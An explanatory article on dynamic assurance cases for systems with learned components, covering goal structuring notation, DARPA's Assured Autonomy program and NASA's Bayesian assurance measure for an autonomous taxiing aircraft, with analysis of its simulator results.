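# Continual and dynamic assurance cases for systems that learn after deployment

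## Assurance cases and why learning after deployment strains them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has the properties its makers claim for it. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The developer or operator normally writes the case before the system enters service, and an authority reads it when deciding whether to approve the system. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, notes that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* lists the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the rail privatisation of 1992 among the events that moved industries from prescribed procedures towards argument.

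A dynamic assurance case is one in which some part changes with data gathered in operation. Three researchers proposed the idea for safety in 2015, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later funded work on cases that stay valid while learned components change. Learned components, such as the usual example of a neural network that reads camera images, get their behaviour from training on data. If the owner retrains the network after approval, or lets it keep learning in service, the approved argument no longer describes the network in use.

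Safety cases were becoming outdated long before machine learning. They initially rely on predictions of how a system will behave. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid therefore thought it almost inevitable that every case would need updating during the system's life. British railway regulations of 1994 already required operators to revise their cases "whenever it is appropriate", but such rules gave little advice on how to do so. The inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety", and Habli applies the phrase to the gap between the documented safety case and the actual one.

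### The parts of an argument

One common way to write such an argument is goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of engineers, defines its current form. A goal is a claim, and the goals beneath it are its sub-claims. A strategy explains how the sub-claims together support the claim above them. A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence. Context sets the scope within which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

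*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) provides a convenient example, an aircraft that taxis without a pilot's input. A camera on the wing films the runway, a neural network estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the centerline, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. The top two goals below follow claims from that paper; the other nodes are illustrative.

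- G1 (goal): The aircraft does not run off the side of the runway while taxiing.
  - C1 (context): The runways, speeds, weather and hours named in the approval.
  - S1 (strategy): Argue that an aircraft close to the centerline is still on the runway.
    - G2 (goal): The aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centerline.
      - S2 (strategy): Argue separately about the network and the controller.
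        - G3 (goal): The network's estimates are accurate enough to steer by.
          - A1 (assumption): Images in operation resemble the test images.
          - A2 (assumption): The network on board is the one the engineers tested.
          - Sn1 (solution): Accuracy results from the tests.
        - G4 (goal): Given such estimates, the controller keeps the aircraft within 2 metres.
          - Sn2 (solution): Simulation results for the controller.

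The argument is that G2 is true if G3 and G4 are true, and that G3 is true if Sn1 is as reported and A1 and A2 hold. SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument, and that the reader has to judge whether the support is adequate. Other notations use different words for much the same parts. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) uses claims, arguments and evidence, and defines an assumption as a claim that someone asserts without justification. Authors tend to leave out assumptions like A2, and Kelly and McDermid complain that it then takes a good deal of detective work to trace the effect of a later change.

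### Three kinds of change

Kelly and McDermid gave rules for tracing how doubt spreads through an assurance case. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to each claim that relies on it. Doubt about an assumption or a context spreads first downwards, because everything beneath the node inherits it, and then upwards. The rules are deliberately pessimistic. They mark potential damage, and an engineer decides which damage is real. The engineer then repairs the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

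The worked example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety argument included a claim that the computer responds within 5 seconds, supported by tests and by a timing analysis that gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds. If engineers later find a flaw in the analysis tool, the timing analysis no longer supports the claim, but the tests still do. The engineers then rerun the analysis on a corrected tool and update the figure if it has changed. This method suits cases where someone notices a change and the system then stays the same while people repair the argument.

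If the environment shifts but the network does not change, A1 fails. Sn1 is still a true record of the tests, but it no longer supports G3. This undermines G2 and, in turn, G1. G4 and its evidence are unaffected. A1 can fail even when the aircraft is well inside C1, on an approved runway at an approved hour. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) shows taxi runs with a network trained in both clear and overcast weather. The anomalies it lists include shadows, obscured markings and a runway intersection that has no centerline. No rule about weather or time of day would have kept the aircraft away from these.

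Retraining breaks A2 instead. The engineers install a new network, but Sn1 is about the old one. Simulator tests by Asaadi and colleagues show how much two versions can differ. They compared two networks with the same architecture but different training data. In three morning tests, the first, trained on clear and overcast afternoons, detected between 85 and 95 per cent of the moments when the aircraft had strayed past 2 metres. The second, trained on clear mornings and clear afternoons, detected 20 per cent late on a clear morning and 1 per cent under cloud at 12:15. The test conditions also differed, so training data may not account for the whole gap, but the first network's results can't be assumed to hold for the second.

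Fresh tests can replace Sn1, and the release date gives a natural time to run them. Sn2 also needs review. If the controller simulations took the old network's typical errors as input, they are out of date too, but the diagram has no line from Sn1 to Sn2 to show this. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge, as a limit of their method, that goal structures leave out dependencies between pieces of evidence.

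With online learning, the network's parameters change while the aircraft is moving. A2 fails at the first update and keeps failing, because by the time engineers have tested one state of the network, the aircraft is running another. The argument also needs a branch for the training software, which now runs on board instead of staying in the laboratory. When Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found possible divisions by zero in the training routines, which could crash the program during online training. Nothing under G1 covers that hazard. S1 is about the only step that none of the three changes affects, because it is purely geometric.

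### A safe system and a sound argument

Writers in this literature use "confidence" for two different probabilities. The first is the probability of an aircraft accident. Aviation authorities commonly set a target level of safety, the highest accident probability per unit of operation that they will accept. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of one runway excursion per million taxi operations. The second is the probability that the argument for that figure is right. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous assurance cases, separates the claim, which may be absolute (for example, that the system has no faults), from confidence, which is a subjective probability that the claim is true. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a related distinction between two kinds of doubt. Statistical doubt belongs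 to the claim, as when a failure rate comes from a limited number of tests. Further doubt comes from defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail even though its evidence is accurate, such as a hazard that nobody thought of.

The second kind of doubt can easily swamp the first. Let *c* be the probability that the argument is sound, *p* the accident probability if it is, and *q* the accident probability if it is not. The overall accident probability is then

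*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

Suppose *p* is the target of one in a million, *c* is 95 per cent, and *q* is one in a thousand. The total is then about five in a hundred thousand, roughly fifty times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. *q* is always a guess, because it describes what happens when the analysis has missed something.

Even 95 per cent confidence is hard to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and found that 95 per cent confidence in the top claim required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A whole safety case has many more components.

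Changes after deployment can move the two probabilities in opposite directions. A retrained network may well steer better than the old one, but confidence in G3 should be lower until someone tests the new one. Denney and Pai worry more about the reverse case, which they call practical drift. Operators relax a safeguard to get more traffic through, no accident follows, and people grow more confident while the risk rises.

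An assurance measure is the computed probability that a stated property of the system holds now or will hold a short time ahead. For the taxiing system, it is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centerline. Asaadi and colleagues call this confidence, but the measure describes the aircraft, and they contrast it with earlier methods that worked from the structure of the argument. Those methods were hard to validate because they relied on subjective data. A model of the aircraft can be checked against the aircraft's actual position, though the argument must still justify trusting the model on another runway.

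### The 2015 proposal

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York set out the idea of a dynamic safety case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. According to Habli's later slides on the paper, the aim was to continuously compute confidence in the safety of ongoing operations, and to revise the reasoning before an accident made revision necessary. The approach has four principles. The work is continuous, because safety is a matter of operation. It is proactive, and looks for precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as for faults and failures. Confidence must be computable from operational data. The argument must be updatable, meaning that it is well-formed at any moment but only partly developed, with open tasks still attached.

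The lifecycle has four steps. Engineers first identify the assurance deficits, the places where the case is uncertain, and tie each to something measurable, called an assurance variable. They then monitor these variables and analyse the data to check whether a deficit has crossed its threshold and how that affects confidence in the claims that depend on it. Finally, they respond by changing the system, the argument or both. For the taxiing aircraft, A1 would be an obvious deficit, and its variable could be the share of camera images that a detector flags as unlike the training data.

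Update rules link the analysis to the response, and Habli gives two examples. In the first, if traffic density reaches a level the argument assumed it would stay below, software removes the branch that relied on that assumption. In the second, if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind it. The second rule looks more useful, because applying the first to A1 would leave G3 without support. Software can remove invalid support, but replacing Sn1 requires new tests.

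The abstract offered only the elements needed to "move towards a formalization". Habli's slides include open questions about how engineers should choose the deficits that matter most, whether Bayesian reasoning is the way to combine confidence across connected claims, and whether rewriting arguments needs its own theory. Denney and Pai later pointed out that this approach, like work that ties safety performance indicators (measured quantities with thresholds) to claims, suggests which part of an argument has failed but leaves implicit how much the risk has changed. Asaadi and colleagues noted five years afterwards that the 2015 paper did not cover systems with learned components. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a later study of robots that work alongside people, still found few applications.

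### Updates within a mission and between missions

The 2015 proposal put computed confidence and revised arguments into a single loop. The later NASA work separates them by who uses the result. A structured argument is mainly meant to convince people, so Asaadi and colleagues think it makes more sense to revise it between missions, at well-defined points. During a mission, the user is a machine, which needs a number or a formula. Their taxiing system turned its assurance measure into one of three commands: continue, slow down or stop. Denney and colleagues call the updates during missions the inner loop and those between missions the outer loop.

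Many runtime monitors already serve the inner loop, though more crudely. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that they usually report only whether a constraint holds and give no probability of failure. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) argues that keeping development evidence separate from runtime evidence leads to fragmented arguments that are hard to maintain. Asaadi and colleagues left for future work how the numbers from a mission should be used in the next revision of the argument.

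A shift in the environment requires both loops. The aircraft has to slow down or stop within seconds when the images look unusual, and afterwards people have to decide whether A1 was ever a reasonable assumption for that runway. Retraining fits the outer loop, since nobody has to release a new network during a taxi run. Online learning fits neither loop, because the system changes at the speed of the inner loop but people would want to review the changes. A developer can hold new parameters back until the mission is over, which turns online learning into frequent retraining. Otherwise, software has to accept or reject each update during the mission, within limits that people approved beforehand, and the assurance case has to include an argument for those limits.

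## What DARPA's Assured Autonomy program asked for

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, with "continual assurance" as its goal. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as assurance of a system's safety and correct functioning that developers give provisionally at design time, then continually monitor, update and evaluate in operation as the system and its surroundings evolve. Giving assurance provisionally departs from normal practice. Denney and colleagues summarise the traditional view as being that an argument that needs changing after the system enters service was invalid to begin with.

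DARPA started the program because existing assurance methods assume that a deployed system does not learn. Most of the standards also assume a human operator. One alternative is to run the autonomous system until its accident record is at least as good as that of the human-operated system it would replace. DARPA (2017) considered this impractical as the only method because it could take millions of physical trials over decades. In the briefing *Assured Autonomy*, program manager Sandeep Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion for such testing.

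DARPA defined a learning-enabled component broadly, as one whose behaviour depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates through learning. The definition covers image classifiers, control policies learned by trial and error, and learned models of how a vehicle moves. It also covers retraining and online learning. Vanderbilt University's project under the program allowed for learning in the design tools, learning while the system runs, and "overnight" learning from the day's operational data.

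### Four technical areas

The first area, design for assurance, was to produce tools for verifying and simulating systems with learned components. The second, monitoring and control, covered software that runs on the vehicle, including monitors that enforce safety limits or detect distribution shift, and learning algorithms that respect safety limits while they learn. The third, dynamic assurance, dealt with the assurance case. DARPA wanted a formal semantics for arguments so that a computer could assess their validity and the confidence they deserve. It also wanted algorithms fast enough to do this in operation. Teams in the fourth area supplied vehicles, simulators and test problems.

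The design teams were to pass their evidence to the dynamic assurance teams and tell the monitoring teams which conditions to watch. The monitors would report whether those conditions held. Neema expected the dynamic assurance teams to formulate the assurance case and guide the design and monitoring teams, so that the argument would determine which proofs and monitors the program needed.

Conditional evidence, which supports a claim only while stated conditions hold, links the areas. Neema's example compares two electronic braking systems. In the first, the driver presses the pedal, and engineers can support the safety claim with ordinary tests and proofs. The second uses a neural network to monitor the road and trigger the brakes. A proof about the network covers only certain inputs, so an onboard monitor has to check that the inputs are still of that kind as the car drives.

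### From a proof to the argument

The Vanderbilt project provides examples of a proof and a monitor. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* describes a proof about whether a small, deliberately misleading disturbance to an image could change the answer given by VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verification tool represents all the disturbed versions of an image as a single mathematical set and computes, layer by layer, every output that the set can produce. It took 574 seconds on one processor core to prove that the network was robust. The result covers only disturbances of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ times a given noise pattern, a tiny range, and does not apply to images outside the set.

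The monitor estimates whether the network is still seeing familiar inputs. Engineers hold back some of the training data for calibration and score each held-back example by how unusual it is. For each new input, the monitor computes *p*, the fraction of calibration examples that are at least as unusual. A single low *p* may be chance, so the monitor also keeps a running product, in which each input contributes the factor

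*εp*^(*ε* − 1), with *ε* between 0 and 1.

If the inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, each factor averages 1 and the product does not tend to grow. A run of unusual inputs makes the product grow quickly. With *ε* at 0.5, an input with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and five such inputs in a row multiply it by 3,125. Karsai's example of a shift is rain. The familiar inputs had precipitation settings from 0 to 20, on a scale up to 100.

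The last step is to connect the monitor to the argument. Denney and colleagues do this in AdvoCATE, NASA's software for building assurance cases, by attaching a condition to a solution node. One condition, for the controller of an underwater vehicle, compares an anomaly score with a threshold of 20. Another requires that a signal has arrived at each of the last three time steps. Monitored data colour the node green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty or red for very low confidence, and the colours spread up to the goals above it. A goal is green only if all its sub-goals are green. Under a strict rule, one red sub-goal turns its parent red. Under a permissive rule, the parent turns red only if none of its other sub-goals is green.

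In the taxiing argument, unfamiliar images would turn Sn1 and G3 red. The strict rule would then turn G2 and G1 red as well. The permissive rule would not, because G4, the claim about the controller, is still green. The permissive rule is wrong here because G2 needs both G3 and G4. The argument itself doesn't change under either rule, because the conditions under which Sn1 counts were part of it from the start. This meets the traditional objection to changing an argument after approval.

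The proof covers a precisely defined set of images, but the monitor checks for a statistical resemblance to the training data. An image can pass the monitor's check and still lie outside every verified set, so the assurance case would need a further argument to connect the monitor to the proof. The proof and monitor used by HRL Laboratories, another team in the program, matched more closely. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), HRL proved safety properties of a mathematical model and then monitored how far the real system departed from that model.

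Retraining is a bigger problem because it breaks A2, but the monitor checks only the inputs. Unless someone adds a condition on the network's version, Sn1 could stay green after engineers install an unverified network. This kind of conditional evidence handles environmental changes much better than learning, even though learning was DARPA's main reason for the program.

Karsai describes another method, which does remain valid when the network learns. It checks each command before the vehicle carries it out, regardless of how the network works. Software computes every position the vehicle could reach over a short period and hands control to a simpler safety controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle. The Vanderbilt team demonstrated this on a small autonomous car. The network's parameters can change at any time without affecting the guarantee, but the guarantee depends on an accurate model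 of the car and on knowing where the obstacles are. Knowing their locations is hard to ensure if another network has to find them.

### The targets

Neema's briefing set out targets for each phase. They were illustrative, and bidders were to propose their own measures along the same lines.

| Measure | 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
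| Monitoring overhead | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The dimensions are the variables that describe the system's state, such as position and speed. Overhead is the extra resource use that monitoring adds, as a share of the system's normal use. The third row measures how large an assurance case the tools can build and evaluate in operation, and the fourth measures how much statistical testing the other evidence can replace.

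A count of evidence items does not measure their quality. If a top claim needs all 1,000 items and they fail independently, 95 per cent confidence in the claim requires about 99.995 per cent confidence in each item. The targets set no limit on false alarms or missed anomalies. They also omit the time needed to restore a valid argument after retraining, which seems a natural measure for a program about systems that learn.

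The target for trials is the most ambitious. A thousandth of the 2017 figure is between 10 and 100 trials. Even 100 trials without a failure would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The previous section's example target for taxiing was one runway excursion per million operations. Nearly all the evidence for such a figure would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors. A certifier would have to accept that evidence in place of trials, and none of the targets measured whether one would.

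### Platforms and teams

DARPA planned an 18-month phase followed by two 15-month phases, starting in 2018 and ending with a capstone demonstration in 2022. The briefing used an unmanned ship as its example. The ship would first learn to recognise other vessels and follow the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and would later learn to trail a vessel that was trying to escape. The first two demonstrations would take place in simulation and the last on a physical stand-in for the ship.

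The program used aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles, and began physical tests in its first phase. DARPA had asked for two platforms, to show that the tools were not tied to one domain. Boeing's test platforms included a modified Cessna, as Inside Defense reported, and Northrop Grumman provided an autonomous underwater vehicle. The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center added a third platform, the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle.

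Several teams worked on dynamic assurance. HRL's contract explicitly covered creating dynamic assurance cases and evaluating them in operation. The NASA group developed AdvoCATE with DARPA support. Vanderbilt built ReSonAte, which estimates the current risk to a vehicle using its state, surroundings, monitors and fault detectors. *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, from Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, describes this kind of work as checking whether design-time guarantees still hold. Collins Aerospace worked on assurance cases that a computer can check, and the University of Pennsylvania joined Vanderbilt on the underwater vehicle.

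In January 2020 DARPA reported on the first phase. Boeing's aircraft detected obstacles and obscured camera images while taxiing, and steered around the obstacles or stopped. On the Army vehicle, HRL used a verified learning method to separate the ground from obstacles in laser scans, and DARPA reported "significant performance improvements" over a baseline. The underwater vehicle inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map, and did in one mission what would normally take several. DARPA gave no figures for these results and did not mention the overhead of the monitors or the number of evidence items. Neema warned that important work remained before the technologies were eligible for real-world deployment.

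### What the program delivered

The program's most visible product is the software collected in the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which has 26 entries, including eight for formal verification and one, AdvoCATE, for assurance cases. That count slightly understates the work on assurance arguments, because Vanderbilt's design toolchain also includes an editor for them and ReSonAte is listed under recovery and resilience. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also credits the program with establishing a research community, with workshops and a competition for neural network verification, and mentions a planned release of the tools through the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

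Two of the program's contracts were extended by more than two years. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*, the end date of HRL's contract moved from May 2022 to September 2024, and its maximum value rose from $10.0 million to $12.6 million. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, Vanderbilt's moved from April 2022 to August 2024, and its value rose from $7.2 million to $9.9 million.

DARPA does not appear to have published a final report on the program, an account of the capstone demonstration, or a comparison of the results with the 2017 targets. Readers therefore cannot tell from public sources whether any team evaluated 1,000 items of conditional evidence or reduced the number of physical trials by a factor of 1,000. The teams did publish experiments, which are better evidence of what the methods can do.

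DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a call for proposals for a later program, contains the closest thing to an official assessment of Assured Autonomy, which was still running. DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitoring and recovery tools, and a framework for assurance cases. It described the framework as a way to argue, with evidence, that developers had identified the major hazards and dealt with their causes, a description that would fit a static assurance case equally well.

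DARPA acknowledged that although the new tools found defects in learned components faster, developers could still repair them only by retraining, which might not remove the defect. It also acknowledged that monitors and recovery methods kept vehicles safe, but a network that handled new situations poorly triggered the fallback so often that the vehicle could not complete its mission. The 2017 targets would not have revealed this problem because they measured the resources that monitoring used but not how often it interrupted missions. ANSR sought a remedy in the learning algorithms themselves, by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

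## Autonomous taxiing: measuring confidence during a run

The taxiing aircraft shows how engineers can compute an assurance measure while a system is running. Asaadi, Denney and Pai did this work at NASA's Ames Research Center while working for the contractors SGT and later KBR.

Asaadi and colleagues write that unnamed "industrial collaborators" supplied the system. The supplier was almost certainly Boeing, because DARPA reported that SGT worked with Boeing on centerline tracking, and *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experimental Boeing system that does the same job. Fremont and colleagues used software to search for conditions that would make the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centerline or left the runway. Retraining the network removed several, but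 not all, of these failures.

### The system and the claim

The camera supplies colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The neural network, which has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, estimates the lateral error and the heading error from each image. The lateral error is the distance from the nose wheel to the centerline, negative on the left and positive on the right. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. The controller steers to reduce both errors. The supplier trained the network offline on images labelled with the true position, and the network does not learn while the aircraft taxis.

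G2, the claim that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centerline, reflects performance objectives that the industrial partner drew up with professional pilots. Written out, its assurance measure is

Pr(|true lateral error| < 2 m).

A simulator can report the true error, but software on the aircraft has to infer it. The claim does not cover obstacles.

### A first attempt, using the network's errors

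The group began with the network alone. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023), which they first presented in 2019, estimates how wrong the network is likely to be on each image. The method, Gaussian process regression, starts from a set of images on which engineers already know the network's error. It predicts the error on a new image from the errors on similar ones:

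predicted error = **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**e**

variance = *k*₀ − **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**k**

Here **e** lists the known errors, *K* holds the similarity between each pair of known images, **k** holds the similarity between the new image and each known one, and *k*₀ is the new image's similarity to itself. If the new image resembles none of the known ones, **k** is close to zero. The predicted error then also goes to zero, which looks reassuring, but the variance rises to its maximum, so the variance is the value to monitor.

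The researchers used a network trained on clear images at noon, and fitted the error model to 600 images from clear and overcast noons. On other images from those conditions, 68 per cent of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91 per cent within two. A normal distribution would give 68 and 95 per cent, so the stated uncertainty was about right. The uncertainty was noticeably higher in fog and at 6pm, which suggested that it could be used to detect distribution shift.

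It was also high for roughly the first 350 images of one run at clear noon, the condition the network had trained in. Some of the actual errors on those images fell outside the two-standard-deviation band. The researchers suspected that their 600 images had not covered the condition well enough.

This method required a lot of computation for images, and it measured similarity using features that the network itself had extracted. If the network extracts similar features from two very different images, the error model will treat an unfamiliar image as familiar. More fundamentally, an accurate network does not guarantee the 2-metre claim, because the aircraft can drift too far while the network measures the drift correctly. The 2020 study therefore modelled the whole aircraft.

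### The Bayesian model

The 2020 model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by conditional probabilities that repeats at every time step. Asaadi and colleagues divided most of the variables into a few ranges, or states, to keep the computation small enough to run on board.

| Variable | Known during taxiing? | States |
|---|---|---|
| True lateral error | No | 9: seven bands of about 0.57 m within the 2 m limits, and one on each side from 2 m to the runway edge |
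| Estimated lateral error | Yes | 6: four bands of 1 m within the limits, and one on each side beyond them |
| Estimated heading error | Yes | 3: −20° to −3°, −3° to 3°, and 3° to 20° |
| Outlier flag | Yes | 2: yes or no |
| Camera image | Yes | Not divided; a list of pixel values |

Three links connect one time step to the next. The true position affects the next true position because an aircraft cannot jump sideways, and the estimated position and heading affect it because the controller steers by them. A table of probabilities, *T*, represents all three links. Each of its 162 rows covers one combination of true position, estimated position and estimated heading (9 × 6 × 3) and gives the probabilities of the nine possible next positions. The researchers started each row with equal probabilities and adjusted them using simulated taxi runs.

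The current image provides separate evidence about the aircraft's true position. To interpret it, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with 280 decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions to sort the image into a group of at least 10 similar training images, whose known positions indicate where the aircraft probably is. The trees are built from different random samples, and combining them gives a more accurate answer than any single tree. The result is a probability for each of the nine positions.

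When the outlier flag is up, the model no longer treats the image as a reliable guide to the aircraft's position. The flag represents a monitor for distribution shift, often called an out-of-distribution detector. The researchers could not tell from the supplier's design whether the system already had one, but they included it because their earlier work had shown that the network was vulnerable to out-of-distribution images.

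The software calculates the assurance measure by adding the probabilities of the seven positions within 2 metres. In one simulated example, the total was about 95 per cent.

The model can also look ahead. If *b*(*y*) is the current probability of position *y*, and *e* and *h* are the network's latest estimates of lateral and heading error, the probability of position *x* at the next step is

*b*′(*x*) = Σ *T*(*x* | *y*, *e*, *h*) *b*(*y*),

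where the sum runs over the nine positions. The software continues for six steps of 0.33 seconds without new observations, so the forecast covers about two seconds. The researchers chose this period because it is how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line, given the width of the runway and the highest permitted taxiing speed. The forecast should become less certain with each step.

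A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking a moving vehicle, is a special case of this kind of model. It usually assumes that sensor errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a constant spread. The taxiing model lets the uncertainty vary from image to image, which suits a camera that works well on one stretch of runway and badly on the next. The model can also use the output of other runtime monitors, as it does with the outlier flag.

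### From a probability to a command

Asaadi and colleagues treat the claim as having failed when

Pr(|true lateral error| ≥ 2 m) ≥ 0.3.

The threshold of 0.3 is based on the industrial partner's engineering judgment and cautious assumptions about the aircraft's movement. A lower threshold would catch more violations but stop the aircraft more often.

Raising an alarm at probability *p* is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of missing a violation is at least (1 − *p*) times the harm of a needless alarm. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore justified if a missed violation is about 2.3 times as harmful as a needless alarm. Such a low ratio may be acceptable for a safety system because crossing the 2-metre line is not yet an accident, and later images give the software further chances to raise the alarm. The paper estimates neither harm and leaves a more principled way of making the decision to future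 work.

A more serious weakness is that the rule would let the aircraft continue when the data are unfamiliar and the model cannot tell where the aircraft is. In that case the model spreads its probability evenly over the nine positions, which the researchers considered an advantage because it expresses ignorance. But seven of the nine positions are within the limits, so the probability of a violation is 2/9, or 0.22, which is below the threshold. The outlier flag could trigger a separate response, but the published rule does not include one.

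Contingency management software chose between continuing, slowing down and stopping by combining the measure and the thresholds with a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the runway from its current state. The industrial partner also asked for the probability of staying within a tighter limit, 1.43 metres, to help integrate the measure into the aircraft. The paper does not specify which values produced which command. The display in Denney and colleagues' slides shows the forecast, the probability of a violation, any input anomaly and the action chosen, so an observer could see why the aircraft was stopping.

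### Results in the simulator

The researchers used about 37,000 images to build Bayesian models for the taxiing system with each of the two differently trained networks. The tests used times and weather that were not included in the development of the networks or the Bayesian models, and the aircraft taxied at constant speed. An alarm meant that the network's estimate had reached 2 metres or, for the Bayesian model, that the 0.3 rule had been triggered.

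The paper reports sensitivity, the share of moments within the 2-metre limit that a method correctly passed, and specificity, the share of violations that it correctly flagged. The table below shows the corresponding errors. A missed violation is a moment when the aircraft was beyond that limit and the method raised no alarm, and a false alarm is a moment when the aircraft was within it and the method raised one.

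| Network's training data | Test | Violations missed by network | Violations missed by Bayesian model | False alarms from network | False alarms from Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30am | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15am | 13% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30am | 15% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
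| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45am | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15pm | 99% | 1% | 0% | 20% |

The network and the Bayesian model differed most in the overcast test at 12:15pm. The network had a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.01, so it never raised a false alarm but missed nearly every violation. A device that always reported "within 2 metres" would have scored nearly the same. The Bayesian model had a specificity of 0.99, so it missed one violation in 100. The model spreads probability evenly when it has no information, and an even spread would not have triggered the rule. Its detections must therefore have come from real evidence in the images that the aircraft was too far out.

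The trade-off was a sensitivity of 0.8, so the model raised a false alarm in one of every five moments when the aircraft was within the limits. Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft is outside the limits 1 per cent of the time. In 10,000 moments, the model would correctly flag 99 of the 100 violations, but it would also flag 1,980 of the 9,900 safe moments. About 95 per cent of its alarms would be false. Not every false alarm would cause a separate stop, since some might only slow the aircraft and consecutive alarms could belong to a single stop. Still, an aircraft with this alarm rate would have trouble finishing its taxi run under cloud.

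The 11:45am test in clear weather is more worrying for safety because the Bayesian model missed a fifth of the violations, even though clear mornings were among the conditions used to build it. It did much better than the network, but that is still a lot for a safeguard to miss. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the network's position estimates may have been biased in both midday tests. They do not explain why the Bayesian model missed so many more violations in clear weather than under cloud.

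The perfect scores in the other three tests are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many violations they contained. If there were 30 independent violations and the model detected them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Successive images from one run are also far from independent, so a long drift counts as many violations but tests the model on only one situation.

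Some of the improvement may come from the choice of thresholds. The network's output counted as an alarm only when it estimated at least 2 metres, whereas the Bayesian model needed only a 30 per cent chance of a violation. Setting the network's alarm at 1.5 metres, for example, might have caught more violations. The researchers wanted to know whether the Bayesian model was a reasonable stand-in for the system, not which detector was better, and were "cautiously optimistic" that it was. They did not test the decision trees on their own, so the results do not show how much the links between time steps contributed.

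The tests also do not show whether the probabilities are accurate. A model can put most moments on the correct side of 0.3 and still be inaccurate when it reports a probability of 95 per cent. The 2019 work compared its stated uncertainty with the actual errors, but the 2020 paper has no equivalent check for the assurance measure and no separate scores for the two-second forecast. The evidence therefore supports using the measure as an alarm more than quoting it as a probability in an assurance case.

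### What ran on the real aircraft

All these figures come from a commercial flight simulator, with screen captures instead of camera images, but the paper describes its subject as a real-world system. It reports that the researchers deployed a display in the system to show the safety observer crew the assurance measure, and that the software translated the measure into commands.

SGT, Collins Aerospace and the University of California, Berkeley integrated their tools with a Boeing simulation and the small aircraft used in the program's first-phase tests. DARPA does not say which team's software made that aircraft avoid obstacles or stop when its camera was obscured. The assurance measure cannot have caused the avoidance, because it does not take obstacles into account. It might have contributed to the stops, but Collins also had its own monitors on Boeing's taxiing platform, according to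 the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

The group's other 2020 paper, *Dynamic Assurance Cases: A Pathway to Trusted Autonomy*, appeared in the magazine *Computer* that December. In the abstract, the group proposes a system architecture and a general framework. Mashkoor, Arcaini and Gargantini (2020) report in *Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, their introduction to the issue, that the group evaluated the approach on an unmanned aircraft with a "generic" taxiing capability. Neither the abstract nor the introduction specifies whether the group did this on a runway or in a simulator.

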